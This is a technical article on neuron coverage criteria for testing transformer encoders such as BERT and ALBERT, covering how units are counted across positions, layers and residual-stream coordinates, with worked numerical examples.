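# Neuron, attention-head and layer coverage for transformer encoders

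## Neuron coverage and the parts of a transformer encoder

Neuron coverage measures how thoroughly a set of test inputs, called a test suite, exercises the inside of a neural network. A tester runs the inputs through the network, records the values of its internal units, and calculates the share of units that met some condition, such as an output above a threshold. Any rule of this kind is a coverage criterion. It divides the network's internal activity into coverage units and scores a test suite by the share of those units it exercises, or by a related measure of spread.

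Software engineers devised the first such criteria in 2017 and 2018, mainly for image classifiers. Other researchers later adapted them to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. An encoder is a kind of transformer that reads a whole text at once and gives each token (a word or a piece of one) a vector of numbers. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, is the best-known encoder. It has more kinds of things to count than an image classifier of that period, and two people who report "neuron coverage" for it may have counted quite different things.

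### Why testers wanted to look inside

When a test suite finds no bugs, it can mean either that the program is sound or that the tests are poor. Software engineers therefore measure test adequacy, which is how much of the program the tests have reached. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that run at least once, and branch coverage is the share of its if-condition outcomes that occur at least once. Some safety standards require such coverage. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a European space standard that requires 100% statement coverage at two criticality levels. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) cites the avionics standard DO-178C, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome on its own.

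Code coverage is nearly useless for testing a neural network. The code is a fixed sequence of matrix operations, so almost any input executes all of it, and what the network has learned is stored in its weights. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of fifteen networks, including digit and photo classifiers, steering-angle predictors and malware detectors, and got 100% line coverage every time. On the same inputs, the share of neurons whose rescaled output exceeded 0.75 ranged from 0.3% to 33.1%.

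That share is neuron coverage. The argument for it is that a neuron with an output of zero has no influence on the neurons after it, much as a statement that never runs has no influence on a program's result. If each neuron responds to its own feature of the input, a neuron whose output stays low throughout testing indicates untested learned behaviour. Pei and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier of cars and faces that has one neuron for noses and one for the colour red. A fault that appears only when both are high stays hidden until somebody tests an image with both features, such as a picture of a clown. However, a photo of a face and a photo of a red car would together cover both neurons, so a test suite could cover them without including such an image.

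They also offered evidence that neuron activity depends on the class of the input. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared an average of 74.2 of their roughly 84 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 45.9. This does not show that each neuron represents a single feature.

The idea spread quickly. By 2020 an ISO/IEC technical report on testing AI systems listed neuron coverage among its white-box measures, according to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024). In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers and stated the assumption behind work on test generation, which is that tests that explore more of a model's behaviour are more likely to find an error.

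### Four criteria and a worked example

Let N be the set of neurons, T the test suite and φ(x, n) the output of neuron n on input x. Neuron coverage (NC) also needs a threshold t:

NC(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : φ(x, n) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x" in place of "for at least one x". Read literally, it counts only the neurons that fire on every input, so adding tests could lower the score but never raise it. The paper's account of its experiments uses "at least one", which is clearly the intended meaning. Where layers differ in output range, Pei and colleagues also rescale each layer's outputs before applying the threshold, separately for each input, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

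Ma and colleagues objected to both the threshold and the rescaling. Neurons differ widely in mean and variance, so a single threshold puts some of them permanently out of reach. And if the rescaling changes from input to input, a value of 0.3 does not stand for the same output twice. Their own criteria take the yardstick from the training data instead. For each neuron they record the lowest and highest outputs on the training set, low_n and high_n. K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) cuts that range into k equal sections and gives the share of sections that the tests reach:

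KMNC(T, k) = Σ_n (number of n's sections that contain φ(x, n) for some x ∈ T) / (k · |N|)

Two boundary criteria look outside the range. Let U be the set of neurons that at least one test pushes above high_n, and L the set that at least one test pushes below low_n. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) are then:

NBC(T) = (|U| + |L|) / (2 · |N|)

SNAC(T) = |U| / |N|

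A layer of three neurons is enough to see how the four behave. The numbers here are invented.

| Neuron | Training range | Output on x₁ | Output on x₂ | Output on x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 to 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| b | −2 to 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| c | 0 to 8 | 5 | 9 | 4.5 |

This example starts with only x₁ and x₂, using t = 1 without rescaling and k = 4. Neurons a and c exceed 1 and b does not, so NC is 2/3. For KMNC, neurons a and b each cover two of their four sections (for a, 0.5 lies in the first and 2.5 in the third). Neuron c covers only one because 9 is above its range, so KMNC is 5/12, or 0.42. The 9 counts towards the boundary criteria instead. One of the three neurons has gone above its range, so SNAC is 1/3, and one of the six boundary regions is covered, so NBC is 1/6.

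When x₃ is added, the outputs of neurons a and c fall in sections that earlier inputs had already reached, and the output of b is below its range. NC, KMNC and SNAC don't change, while NBC doubles to 1/3. No further test could lower any of the four scores, because a unit stays covered once an input has reached it. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, call this property monotonicity and think every coverage criterion should have it.

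The same table shows that rescaling each input separately can lower a neuron's value even when its output rises. The output of neuron a rises from 0.5 on x₁ to 2.5 on x₂, but its rescaled value falls from 0.31 to 0.24 because the output of c rises by more. With a threshold of 0.3, x₁ would cover neuron a but x₂ would not.

### What happened when others tested the idea on images

The early evidence for neuron coverage was favourable but limited. Pei and colleagues searched for digit images on which similar networks disagree, with and without a reward for activating new neurons. The reward made the images more varied in all three runs, measured by pixel distance from the starting image, but it also reduced the number of disagreements found (from 871 to 776 in one run). They considered the added variety worth the reduction, since many of the extra disagreements found without the reward would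 share a root cause.

Ma and colleagues tested their criteria with adversarial samples, inputs altered slightly to make the model predict wrongly. Adding such samples from one standard attack to the test images of a small digit classifier raised KMNC from 39.7% to 52.3% (with k = 10,000), NBC from 9.1% to 16.2% and SNAC from 13.5% to 27.7%. NC hardly changed in the same kind of comparison. But the added samples doubled the suite from 10,000 images to 20,000, and the comparison had no control suite with 10,000 more ordinary images. Since adding images cannot lower these scores, some of the rise might have come from adding any new images.

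Soon after, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that produced the tests. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) then ran a much larger check on NC in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified two standard attacks to spread activity over more neurons, generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, and correlated NC with the attacks' success rate. Of 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, only 2 gave a strong positive correlation, and 33 gave a negative one. They conclude in their abstract that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects, but seven of the eight correlations in their table, averaged over networks, lie within 0.1 of zero. It is safer to conclude that NC has no dependable relation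 to defect detection, which still counts against using it. Sun and colleagues had already conceded that NC is too easy to satisfy, since a few training inputs can bring it to 100%, and had proposed counting pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. In the strictest version, two inputs cover a pair if changing from one input to the other switches the earlier neuron on or off, leaves the rest of its layer as it was, and thereby switches the later neuron too. Kim and colleagues defend coverage on different grounds. A suite made up only of edge cases may find many faults and still cover little, so in their view coverage and fault-finding are separate qualities that shouldn't be expected to track each other. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain what a high coverage score is useful for.

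Another problem is that an NC figure means little without its threshold t, even on the image models for which Pei and colleagues designed the metric. Before any attack, the suites in the Harel-Canada experiments had an average NC of 86% at t = 0 and 1.2% at t = 0.75.

### One sentence through BERT-base

A coverage criterion defines what the units are and when a unit counts as exercised. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) build their general definition of coverage from these two parts in *Antidote or Placebo?*, which compares several criteria on transformers. Choosing the units looks easy in a plain image classifier, because each layer is a list of neurons, but in a transformer encoder it takes some knowledge of the model's internal structure.

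For example, BERT-base, which has 12 layers, could be trained further to label film reviews as positive or negative. The input "The film was not bad at all." has eight tokens: seven words and a full stop. BERT adds a marker at the start and another at the end, which makes ten token positions.

**Embeddings.** BERT looks up each token's row in a learned table, a vector of 768 coordinates. It adds a learned vector for the position and another for the text segment, then normalizes the sum. The result is a grid H with ten rows and 768 columns. Each row is the start of the residual stream at that position, the vector that successive layers read from and add to.

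**Attention.** Every layer has 12 attention heads working in parallel. A head multiplies each row of H by three learned matrices (plus biases) to get a query, a key and a value, each with 64 numbers. Stacked over the ten positions, these form the matrices Q, K and V, and the head computes:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √64)

head output = A V

Row i of A contains the attention weights that position i gives to each of the ten positions. Softmax replaces every score s_j in a row by exp(s_j) divided by the sum of the exponentials in that row, so each weight lies between 0 and 1 and each row adds up to 1. For example, if the row for "bad" in one head has a score of 2 for "not", 1 for "bad" itself and 0 for the other eight positions, the weights are about 0.41 for "not", 0.15 for "bad" and 0.055 for each of the others. The head's output for "bad" is the sum of the value vectors multiplied by these weights.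 Sekhon and colleagues later used attention weights as the units of a masked criterion for text models.

**Projection, addition, normalization.** Side by side, the 12 head outputs give 768 numbers per position. A learned matrix W_O mixes them, and the layer adds the result to the vector that was already there:

M = LN(H + [head₁ … head₁₂] W_O + b_O)

LN is layer normalization, which works on each position separately. For a vector u whose 768 coordinates have mean μ and standard deviation σ, it gives:

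LN(u)_i = g_i · (u_i − μ) / σ + c_i

Each coordinate has its own learned gain g_i and bias c_i. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator keeps the division numerically stable when σ is close to zero.

**Feed-forward network.** Each row of M then passes through two more matrices with a nonlinear function between them, followed by another addition and another normalization:

F = GELU(M W₁ + b₁)

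H′ = LN(M + F W₂ + b₂)

W₁ expands each vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers, and W₂ reduces it back to 768. GELU(z) is z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Large positive values pass almost unchanged (GELU(2) is about 1.95), large negative values become nearly zero, and the output never goes below about −0.17. The 3,072 values in each row of F are the feed-forward hidden units. They are the closest match to the neurons of *DeepXplore* because each is the result of applying a nonlinear function to its own weighted sum.

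GELU's output can fall only slightly below zero, to −0.17, which matters for NBC because it counts values below a neuron's training range. The image networks that Ma and colleagues tested used ReLU, which turns every negative value into 0. A ReLU neuron that output 0 at any point in training can never fall below its training range, which helps explain why SNAC was higher than NBC in most of their settings.

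**Classifier.** H′ becomes the H of the next layer, which repeats these steps with its own weights. After the twelfth layer, the classifier takes only one row, the vector at the start marker. It passes this vector through one more 768-by-768 layer with a tanh function, and then through a small matrix with one output for each label. The classifier does not use the other nine rows, so the layer-12 feed-forward hidden units at those positions have no effect on the prediction, although a tester who records all of F will count them.

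BERT normalizes after each residual addition, so every layer outputs normalized vectors. Many later models, including GPT-2, normalize before each sublayer and compute H + Sublayer(LN(H)). They pass the running sum from layer to layer without rescaling it, so its values can grow with depth.

For the ten-position sentence, a tester who records everything gets the following quantities:

| Part of the encoder | Values in one layer | Values in all 12 layers |
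|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 12 × 10 × 10 = 1,200 | 14,400 |
| Head outputs | 12 × 64 × 10 = 7,680 | 92,160 |
| Feed-forward hidden units | 3,072 × 10 = 30,720 | 368,640 |
| Layer outputs | 768 × 10 = 7,680 | 92,160 |

A longer sentence raises all of these numbers, and the number of attention weights grows with the square of the length. The network's own weights stay the same, and BERT-base has 36,864 feed-forward hidden units at any length. Each unit takes ten values on this sentence, one per position. The formulas for NC, KMNC, NBC and SNAC all require a single output φ(x, n) for each neuron and input, so a tester first has to decide how to reduce the ten values to one.

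## What counts as a neuron when weights are shared across positions

A feed-forward hidden unit in BERT applies the same weights at every token position, so it has ten values on "The film was not bad at all.", but the coverage formulas take only one value per neuron. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) identifies a neuron's activation by just two indices, the neuron's layer and its place in that layer.

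Convolutional and recurrent networks also share weights. A convolutional layer in an image model applies the same small filter at every location, and each filter's grid of outputs forms a channel, or feature map. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time, using the same weights at each step. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) measured neuron coverage in self-driving car models of both kinds. It averaged each feature map to one number before applying the threshold, but counted every neuron at every step of a recurrent network as a separate neuron, and did not explain the difference.

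The neuron totals in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) fit the same two conventions. Its ResNet50 image classifier has 26,570 neurons for a dataset with 10 classes and 27,560 for one with 1,000 classes and much larger images. The 990 extra neurons match the 990 extra classes, so each channel must count once whatever the image size. Its recurrent text model has 32,769 neurons, which fits counting 256 units at each of 128 steps, plus one output.

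### Four ways to combine positions

Let h_p(x, n) be the value of unit n at position p when the model reads text x, which has P positions. A tester can choose among four rules:

| Rule | Output to use in the coverage formulas |
|---|---|
| Separate units | φ(x, (n, p)) = h_p(x, n), with one unit for each pair of n and p |
| Average | φ(x, n) = (1/P) · Σ_p h_p(x, n) |
| Maximum | φ(x, n) = max_p h_p(x, n) |
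| First token | φ(x, n) = h_1(x, n) |

*White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage* (Sekhon, Ji and colleagues, 2022) counts the same hidden unit at each position as a separate neuron. This keeps the most information, including where in the text a unit responded. But most positions in a sentence have little fixed meaning. In the example, "bad" is at position 6. If the reviewer had begun with "Honestly," the extra word and comma would have moved "bad" to position 8, and the same hidden unit's response to the same word would have counted as new coverage.

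Ren and colleagues average a neuron's response over all tokens in the input. They argue that this reduces noise, gives a stable value for the whole text and takes little compute. It also makes the score depend less on a word's position. However, a strong response to one word can have the same average as a weak response to every word.

The maximum rule preserves a high activation that occurs at only one word. Under NC, a unit counts as covered if it exceeds the threshold at any position, though the tester no longer knows where or how often it did. A closely related approach treats every position as a separate input. *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (2020) does this for convolutional layers, so that N images with H × W locations become N · H · W inputs to the same filters. This approach suits the feed-forward part of a transformer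 well because that part processes each position on its own, so a ten-position sentence gives it ten inputs.

NC and SNAC give the same score whether we take a unit's maximum over positions or treat each position as a separate input. KMNC scores can differ. If a unit's value is 6 at one position, 2 at another and −0.15 everywhere else, the maximum covers only the section that contains 6, while separate inputs can cover three sections. NBC scores can also differ, because the maximum discards low values that might fall below the training range.

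The first-token rule uses only the start marker, the position that BERT's classifier reads. In layer 12, ignoring the other positions loses nothing that affects the prediction. In earlier layers it can, because attention in a later layer may carry information from any word to the start marker. Before layer 1, the vector at the start marker is the same for every text, so any variation there must come through attention. A unit that detects a particular word would probably respond at the word itself, where this rule doesn't count it.

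*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which studies individual neurons in a model for images and text, uses a similar rule. It implements four ways of handling positions but bases its main analyses on the last token of the prompt, which has the same form for every input. It also uses one rule within each ranking of neurons, since mixing rules would confuse the effect of position with differences in what the model represents. Coverage scores are likewise comparable only when they use the same rule, because an NC of 80% computed from averages measures something different from an NC of 80% computed from maxima.

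How much the choice matters depends partly on how many units respond to single words. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for such units in OPT models, which are decoders (transformers that predict text from left to right). It called a unit a token detector if only one to five tokens could trigger it and the tokens that nearly always did so accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 token detectors. That is only about 0.2% of its hidden units, but the definition is strict.

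*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found that the most common type among the neurons it classified fires roughly when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. Others respond to the previous token, and some fire throughout one kind of text, such as non-English text. Averaging across positions would dilute the response to a single word but preserve the response to non-English text. Both papers studied decoders, so the proportions in BERT may differ.

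### How many units BERT-base has

Ren and colleagues count four outputs in each layer: the concatenated heads (768 values), the attention output after the projection W_O (768), the feed-forward hidden values (3,072) and the feed-forward output (768). With one averaged value for each, BERT-base has:

(3,072 + 3 × 768) × 12 = 64,512 units

Ren and colleagues leave out the queries, keys and values because they regard these as factors in the attention computation, not activation units. This choice is debatable, because they do count the projected attention output, which is a linear function of the concatenated heads they also count. Only the 36,864 feed-forward hidden units, 57% of the total, closely match the neurons that Pei and colleagues counted. Adding queries, keys and values would bring the total to 92,160, and Ren and colleagues suggest that future criteria should try including them.

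Sekhon and colleagues count the 768 coordinates of the vector at each position, with a maximum length of 128. Their formula has 13 layers, presumably the 12 encoder layers and the embeddings:

128 × 768 × 13 = 1,277,952 units

They print the result of this multiplication as about 0.1 million, which is the figure for one layer (128 × 768 = 98,304). The error understates the share of position vectors in their criterion, which also counts about 2 million attention weights. The printed figures imply that position vectors make up about 5% of all units, but the actual share is about 35%.

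The gap between 64,512 and 1,277,952 comes only partly from how the two papers treat positions, because they also count different outputs. The next table separates the two choices.

| Outputs counted in BERT-base | One unit for all positions | Separate units at 128 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer outputs and embeddings (Sekhon and colleagues) | 9,984 | 1,277,952 |
| Feed-forward hidden values only | 36,864 | 4,718,592 |
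| Four outputs per layer (Ren and colleagues) | 64,512 | 8,257,536 |

For the same outputs, counting each position separately always multiplies the number of units by 128. KMNC stores two range limits and k yes-or-no records for each unit. With k = 100, the four outputs need about 6.6 million stored values if the tester averages over positions and about 842 million if every position is separate. Criteria that store how each pair of neurons in a layer varies together would need 128² = 16,384 times as much space with separate positions as with averaging.

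### An average depends on the length of the text

Suppose that a hidden unit has the value 6 on one token and −0.15 on all the others. These numbers are invented, but −0.15 is a realistic resting value for GELU. In a text with P tokens the average is:

(6 − 0.15 · (P − 1)) / P = −0.15 + 6.15 / P

This is 0.36 in a 12-token sentence and −0.05 in a 60-token one. With a threshold of 0.25, the unit counts as covered in the short sentence but not in the long one, although it responded to the same word with the same strength. The cut-off is between 15 and 16 tokens, and lowering the threshold to zero only moves it to 41 tokens.

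The four rules treat this unit as follows, assuming that the word is not at the start marker:

| Rule | 12 tokens | 60 tokens | Covered at a threshold of 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | 6 at one position, −0.15 at 11 | 6 at one position, −0.15 at 59 | One position in each text |
| Average | 0.36 | −0.05 | Only in the short text |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | In both |
| First token | −0.15 | −0.15 | In neither |

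Texts in real test suites are often long enough for this to matter. Five of the six datasets that Ren and colleagues used average about 20 to 40 words per text, and the sixth averages 233 (AG News according to their table, IMDB according to part of their text). A 20-word text has at least 22 tokens once BERT has added its two markers. At 22 tokens, the invented unit's average is 0.13, which is below 0.25, the lowest threshold in their NC results. To exceed that threshold, the peak would have to be above 8.65 in a 22-token text and above about 94 in a 235-token text.

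These figures assume the tester applies the threshold directly to the averages. Rescaling each layer from 0 to 1 first, as Pei and colleagues sometimes do, would change the cut-offs. As the text gets longer, a one-word peak would still shrink relative to units that stay active throughout.

Taking the ranges from training data doesn't remove the problem either. If every training text has between 20 and 40 tokens and triggers the unit once, the unit's averages run from about 0.00 to 0.16. A 12-token test sentence with the same trigger word gives 0.36, which is above the training range, so both SNAC and NBC rise. A tester could easily mistake this for unusual behaviour inside the model, when only the sentence's length is unusual.

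### Long inputs and padding

When each position counts as a separate unit, longer texts can cover more units. A suite whose longest text has 40 tokens can reach at most 40 of the 128 positions, or 31% of the units, however many and varied its texts are. A single 128-token text has a value at every position. The training ranges for late positions are also less reliable because fewer training texts extend that far, so an ordinary long text can fall outside them and raise boundary coverage.

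The maximum rule favours long texts for a different reason, which is that they give each unit more chances to exceed the threshold. If a unit had an independent 1% chance of exceeding it at each position, a 12-token text would cover the unit with probability 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%, and a 60-token text with probability 45%. Positions in a real sentence are not independent, so the actual probabilities would differ, but adding positions can never lower a maximum. Of the four rules, only the first-token rule takes a single value from each text without combining values across positions.

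Padding complicates this further. Models usually process texts in batches, and software fills the shorter texts with a padding token until all have the same length. An attention mask keeps the padding from affecting the real tokens, but the model typically still calculates values at the padded positions. If a tester records those values, a ten-token sentence can cover units at position 100, where there is no word. Many of the recorded values would then come from padding. Question pairs in QQP, a dataset both teams used, average 22 words, which with the markers fill only about a fifth of 128 positions.

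Padding can change an average just as much. If the invented unit also stays at −0.15 on padding, averaging over all 128 positions gives −0.10 for the 12-token sentence, instead of 0.36 over the real tokens. Every other length would give −0.10 too, which would remove both the length effect and the peak. Neither Sekhon and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues say whether they exclude padding, so anyone reproducing their scores would have to check the code.

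It is sensible to exclude padding by default and to compare only suites with similar length distributions. A tester can also restrict the count to certain positions. *testRNN* (2019), a tool for recurrent networks, measures changes in the hidden state at each step and lets the tester select a range of steps, such as the last 50 out of 500.

### Is a token like a location in an image?

Ren and colleagues justify averaging by analogy with convolutional networks. A transformer applies the same parameters to every token, much as a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every location, and coverage tools for image models commonly pool each channel over its locations. The comparison of weights is correct, but it is less clear that it justifies averaging.

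An image classifier usually receives images of a fixed size, so a response at one of 1,024 locations always contributes 1/1,024 of its value to the average, and ranges measured on the training data already reflect that. Texts vary in length, so the divisor changes from one input to the next. Cutting every text to the same length and discarding shorter ones would keep the divisor constant, but few testers would accept the loss of data.

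Many image classifiers also compute this average. The ResNet20 that Usman and colleagues tested has a global average pooling layer, which reduces each channel to its mean over the image, so a tester who averages the last feature maps records a quantity that the network uses. BERT's classifier doesn't compute such an average, so the mean over words in the last layer may be high or low without affecting the label.

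People who work on image models also disagree about what a neuron is. *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) defines a feature map as a collection of neurons, so each location would be a separate neuron. Recurrent networks are arguably a closer precedent for text encoders, since both process sequences of varying length. Tian and colleagues counted a recurrent network's steps separately, and Ma and colleagues likewise suggested unrolling the network and letting the input x be a whole sequence.

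Averaging is still reasonable as a measure of how a unit behaves over a whole text that takes little compute. Treating positions as separate inputs suits feed-forward hidden units better if the tester wants to know whether any word has triggered a unit, a question closer to the original idea of neuron coverage. It also needs no more storage than the average, because all positions update the same record.

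### Twelve layers with one set of weights

Some encoders also share weights across layers. *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reduced the size of BERT partly by using the same attention and feed-forward weights in every layer. ALBERT-base has 12 layers and vectors of 768 coordinates, like BERT-base, but it applies the same layer 12 times and so has about 12 million parameters instead of 108 million.

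ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer. A tester can count each use separately, which gives 64,512 units under the scheme of Ren and colleagues, or count the shared weights once, which gives 5,376. Ren and colleagues include ALBERT among their models and list it with 12 layers, but give no rule for counting shared layers. They combine positions because the same parameters act on every token, and that reasoning would apply equally to ALBERT's layers.

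The best argument for counting twelve sets of neurons is that the shared layer receives different inputs each time it is used. Lan and colleagues measured the distance and the angle between the vectors entering and leaving each layer in the 24-layer ALBERT-large. Neither fell to zero, and they describe the vectors as "oscillating rather than converging". They contrast this with Deep Equilibrium Models, which also share weights but reach a point where a layer's output equals its input. After that point, counting another use of the layer would only count the same values again. In ALBERT, a hidden unit can be inactive in layer 2 and active in layer 9 on the same word, so a test that reaches only one of these states leaves the other untested.

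However, the twelve uses of a unit are not independently learned functions. Lan and colleagues also found that the vectors change more smoothly from layer to layer in ALBERT than in BERT, so a unit's values in neighbouring layers may often be similar. If so, 90% coverage of 64,512 units would represent less variety in ALBERT than in BERT-base.

For NC with a fixed threshold, it is possible to say how far apart the two counts can be. Let C₁ be the share of shared units that exceed the threshold in at least one layer, and C₁₂ the share of all unit-and-layer pairs that do. Each unit in C₁ contributes between one and twelve covered pairs, so:

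C₁ / 12 ≤ C₁₂ ≤ C₁

If C₁ is 96%, C₁₂ can be anything from 8% to 96%. KMNC and the boundary criteria have no such simple relation, because combining the layers also combines their training ranges, and a value that is normal in layer 9 may be far outside anything seen in layer 2. Counting each use separately, with its own range, is safer for finding unusual behaviour at a particular depth. Reporting C₁ as well would show how much of the apparent coverage gap comes from weights that the tests have already exercised in another layer.

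## The residual stream: coordinates without a fixed meaning

Sekhon and colleagues count the 768 coordinates of every layer's output as neurons. Ren and colleagues count the same 768 coordinates in the two vectors that each layer adds to the residual stream, the projected attention output and the feed-forward output. Counting coordinates one by one makes sense only if each has a role of its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the residual stream as having no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes its coordinate axes more significant than any other set of perpendicular directions.

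### Rotating the stream without changing the model

Let the row vector x be the residual stream at one position, and let Q be an orthogonal matrix, so that QQᵀ is the identity. Multiplying x by Q rotates it (or reflects it) without changing its length. Leaving normalization aside for the moment, anyone with access to the weights can rotate the whole stream in four steps:

1. Multiply the embeddings by Q, so that the stream starts as xQ instead of x.
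2. Replace every matrix W_in that reads from the stream with QᵀW_in. The layer then computes xQQᵀW_in, which equals xW_in, as before.
3. Replace every matrix W_out that writes to the stream with W_outQ, and rotate its bias too. If the layer used to add z, it now adds zQ, and the sum is (x + z)Q.
4. Replace the matrix with which the classifier reads the stream, W_head, with QᵀW_head, which undoes the rotation.

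The new model gives the same output as the old one on every input, but the coordinates of its residual stream have different values.

Rotating the residual stream can change NC without changing the input to a hidden unit, if the unit's weights are rotated too. Suppose a test input produces the vector (1, 1) and the threshold is 0.5. Both coordinates exceed the threshold, so NC is 100%. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees gives (√2, 0), and NC falls to 50%. A hidden unit with weights 0.5 and 0.3 on the two coordinates received 0.8 before the rotation. Rotating its weights the same way gives about 0.57 and −0.14, so it still receives 0.8.

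The turn can also reverse a comparison between tests:

| Vector before the turn | NC | Vector after the turn | NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 100% | (√2, 0) | 50% |
| (0, 1) | 50% | (0.71, 0.71) | 100% |

A tester would prefer the first input in one model and the second input in the other, although the two models behave identically.

Taking ranges from the training data doesn't help. Suppose all training vectors lie on the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), so each coordinate ranges from −1 to 1. The test vector (−1, 1) is off this line, but both its coordinates are within range, so SNAC is zero. After the rotation, the training vectors all have a second coordinate of 0, while the test vector becomes (0, √2), so SNAC rises to 50%. Averaging over positions, as Ren and colleagues do, doesn't help either, because rotating the vectors rotates their average in the same way.

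### Normalization decides whether the rotation is exact

The four steps left out normalization, which acts on the stream itself. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that the rotation leaves the model's output unchanged when the model uses RMSNorm, a simpler variant of layer normalization that divides a vector by its length. A rotation preserves length, so RMSNorm(xQ) = RMSNorm(x)Q. *SliceGPT* uses this to compress language models by rotating the stream so that its least important directions line up with coordinates that can be deleted.

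*ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, specifies that the embeddings, all layers and the output head must share the same rotation Q. *GLF-Q* (2026) applies the rotation to vision transformers, where the classification head absorbs the inverse rotation, so the scores for each label stay the same. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) warns that such a rotation can generally go undetected because it doesn't change the outputs.

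Layer normalization also does two things that prevent the stream from being rotated freely. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. It also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. In a model that normalizes before each sublayer, such as GPT-2, Ashkboos and colleagues remove both obstacles by folding the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream and the gains into the matrices that read from it. Any rotation then leaves the model's output unchanged. *QuaRot* (2024), which builds on their theorem, states that this requires normalization to come before each block and to include no per-coordinate rescaling.

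BERT normalizes after each addition, so the normalized vector goes to two places. One copy enters the next sublayer, and the other travels along the skip path to the next addition. Folding the gains into the sublayer's reading matrix would leave them missing from the skip path, so they have to stay in the normalization. There they conflict with the rotation. For the rotated model to match the original, it would have to replace the gains g with the matrix Qᵀ diag(g) Q. With gains of 2 and 1 and the 45-degree turn, this is:

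| | To coordinate 1 | To coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From coordinate 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| From coordinate 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Each coordinate would need to receive −0.5 times the other, but a gain can only rescale a coordinate, not mix it with another. If both gains were 2, the off-diagonal entries would be zero and the problem would disappear. In BERT, then, an exact rotation can mix only coordinates with equal gains and must leave the all-equal direction in place. Normalizing after the addition does not by itself prevent an exact rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues write their forward pass that way, and their proof still works because their RMSNorm has no gains.

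Another way around the problem is to put an extra matrix on the skip connections. Ashkboos and colleagues do this because they found that signals in different blocks were not aligned and wanted a separate rotation for each block. BERT-base has 24 skip connections, and a 768-by-768 matrix on each would add about 14 million parameters to its 108 million. The enlarged model would make the same predictions with different coordinates, so BERT's gains weaken the rotation argument but don't refute it. The gains give each coordinate its own scale, which is some reason to treat the axes as special, but having its own scale doesn't give a coordinate a meaning.

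Reordering the coordinates always preserves the model's function exactly, even in BERT, as long as the gains and biases move with them. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) uses one shared reordering across all residual connections to line up separately trained models. Reordering doesn't affect coverage, because it changes only how the units are numbered.

### Hidden units and attention weights keep their values

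This argument does not apply to the feed-forward hidden units. Each receives the same input in the rotated model as before, so its output and all four coverage scores are unchanged.

Rotating the hidden units would also change what the network computes, because GELU acts on each value separately. If two units receive 2 and −2, they output 1.95 and −0.05. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives 0 and −2.83, which GELU maps to 0 and −0.007, and rotating back cannot recover the 1.95. The nonlinearity therefore gives the units a preferred basis, a set of axes fixed by the computation itself. This does not guarantee that each unit has one clear meaning. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports an emerging consensus that networks have some tendency towards units with individual roles, but describes the question as far from settled.

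Attention weights don't change either, because they depend on the products of queries and keys, which are computed from the stream by matrices that cancel the rotation. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves a stronger result, in which each block also applies its own rotation to its queries and keys. This changes the queries and keys but not the attention scores, because it rotates them together.

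This matters for the suggestion by Ren and colleagues that future criteria should include queries, keys and values. Within one head, the 64 coordinates of the queries and keys have no fixed axes. The same is true of the values and the head outputs. If R is a 64-by-64 orthogonal matrix, a head with attention weights A and values V can use VR instead, provided that its part of W_O becomes RᵀW_O:

A · VR · RᵀW_O = A · V · W_O

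No normalization comes between V and W_O, so this works exactly in BERT, regardless of its normalization gains. The coordinates of the concatenated head outputs that Ren and colleagues count are therefore less fixed than those of BERT's residual stream.

### Do trained models favour their own coordinates?

The rotation argument shows that a model could work equally well with other axes. Even so, there is now fair evidence that training makes the existing axes special, at least in models that generate text.

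Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked into reports that a few coordinates in large transformers take very large values. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of a residual vector should resemble draws from a normal distribution, whose kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) is 3. In a model with 200 million parameters, they found "wildly non-Gaussian" distributions. After they randomly rotated the same vectors, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

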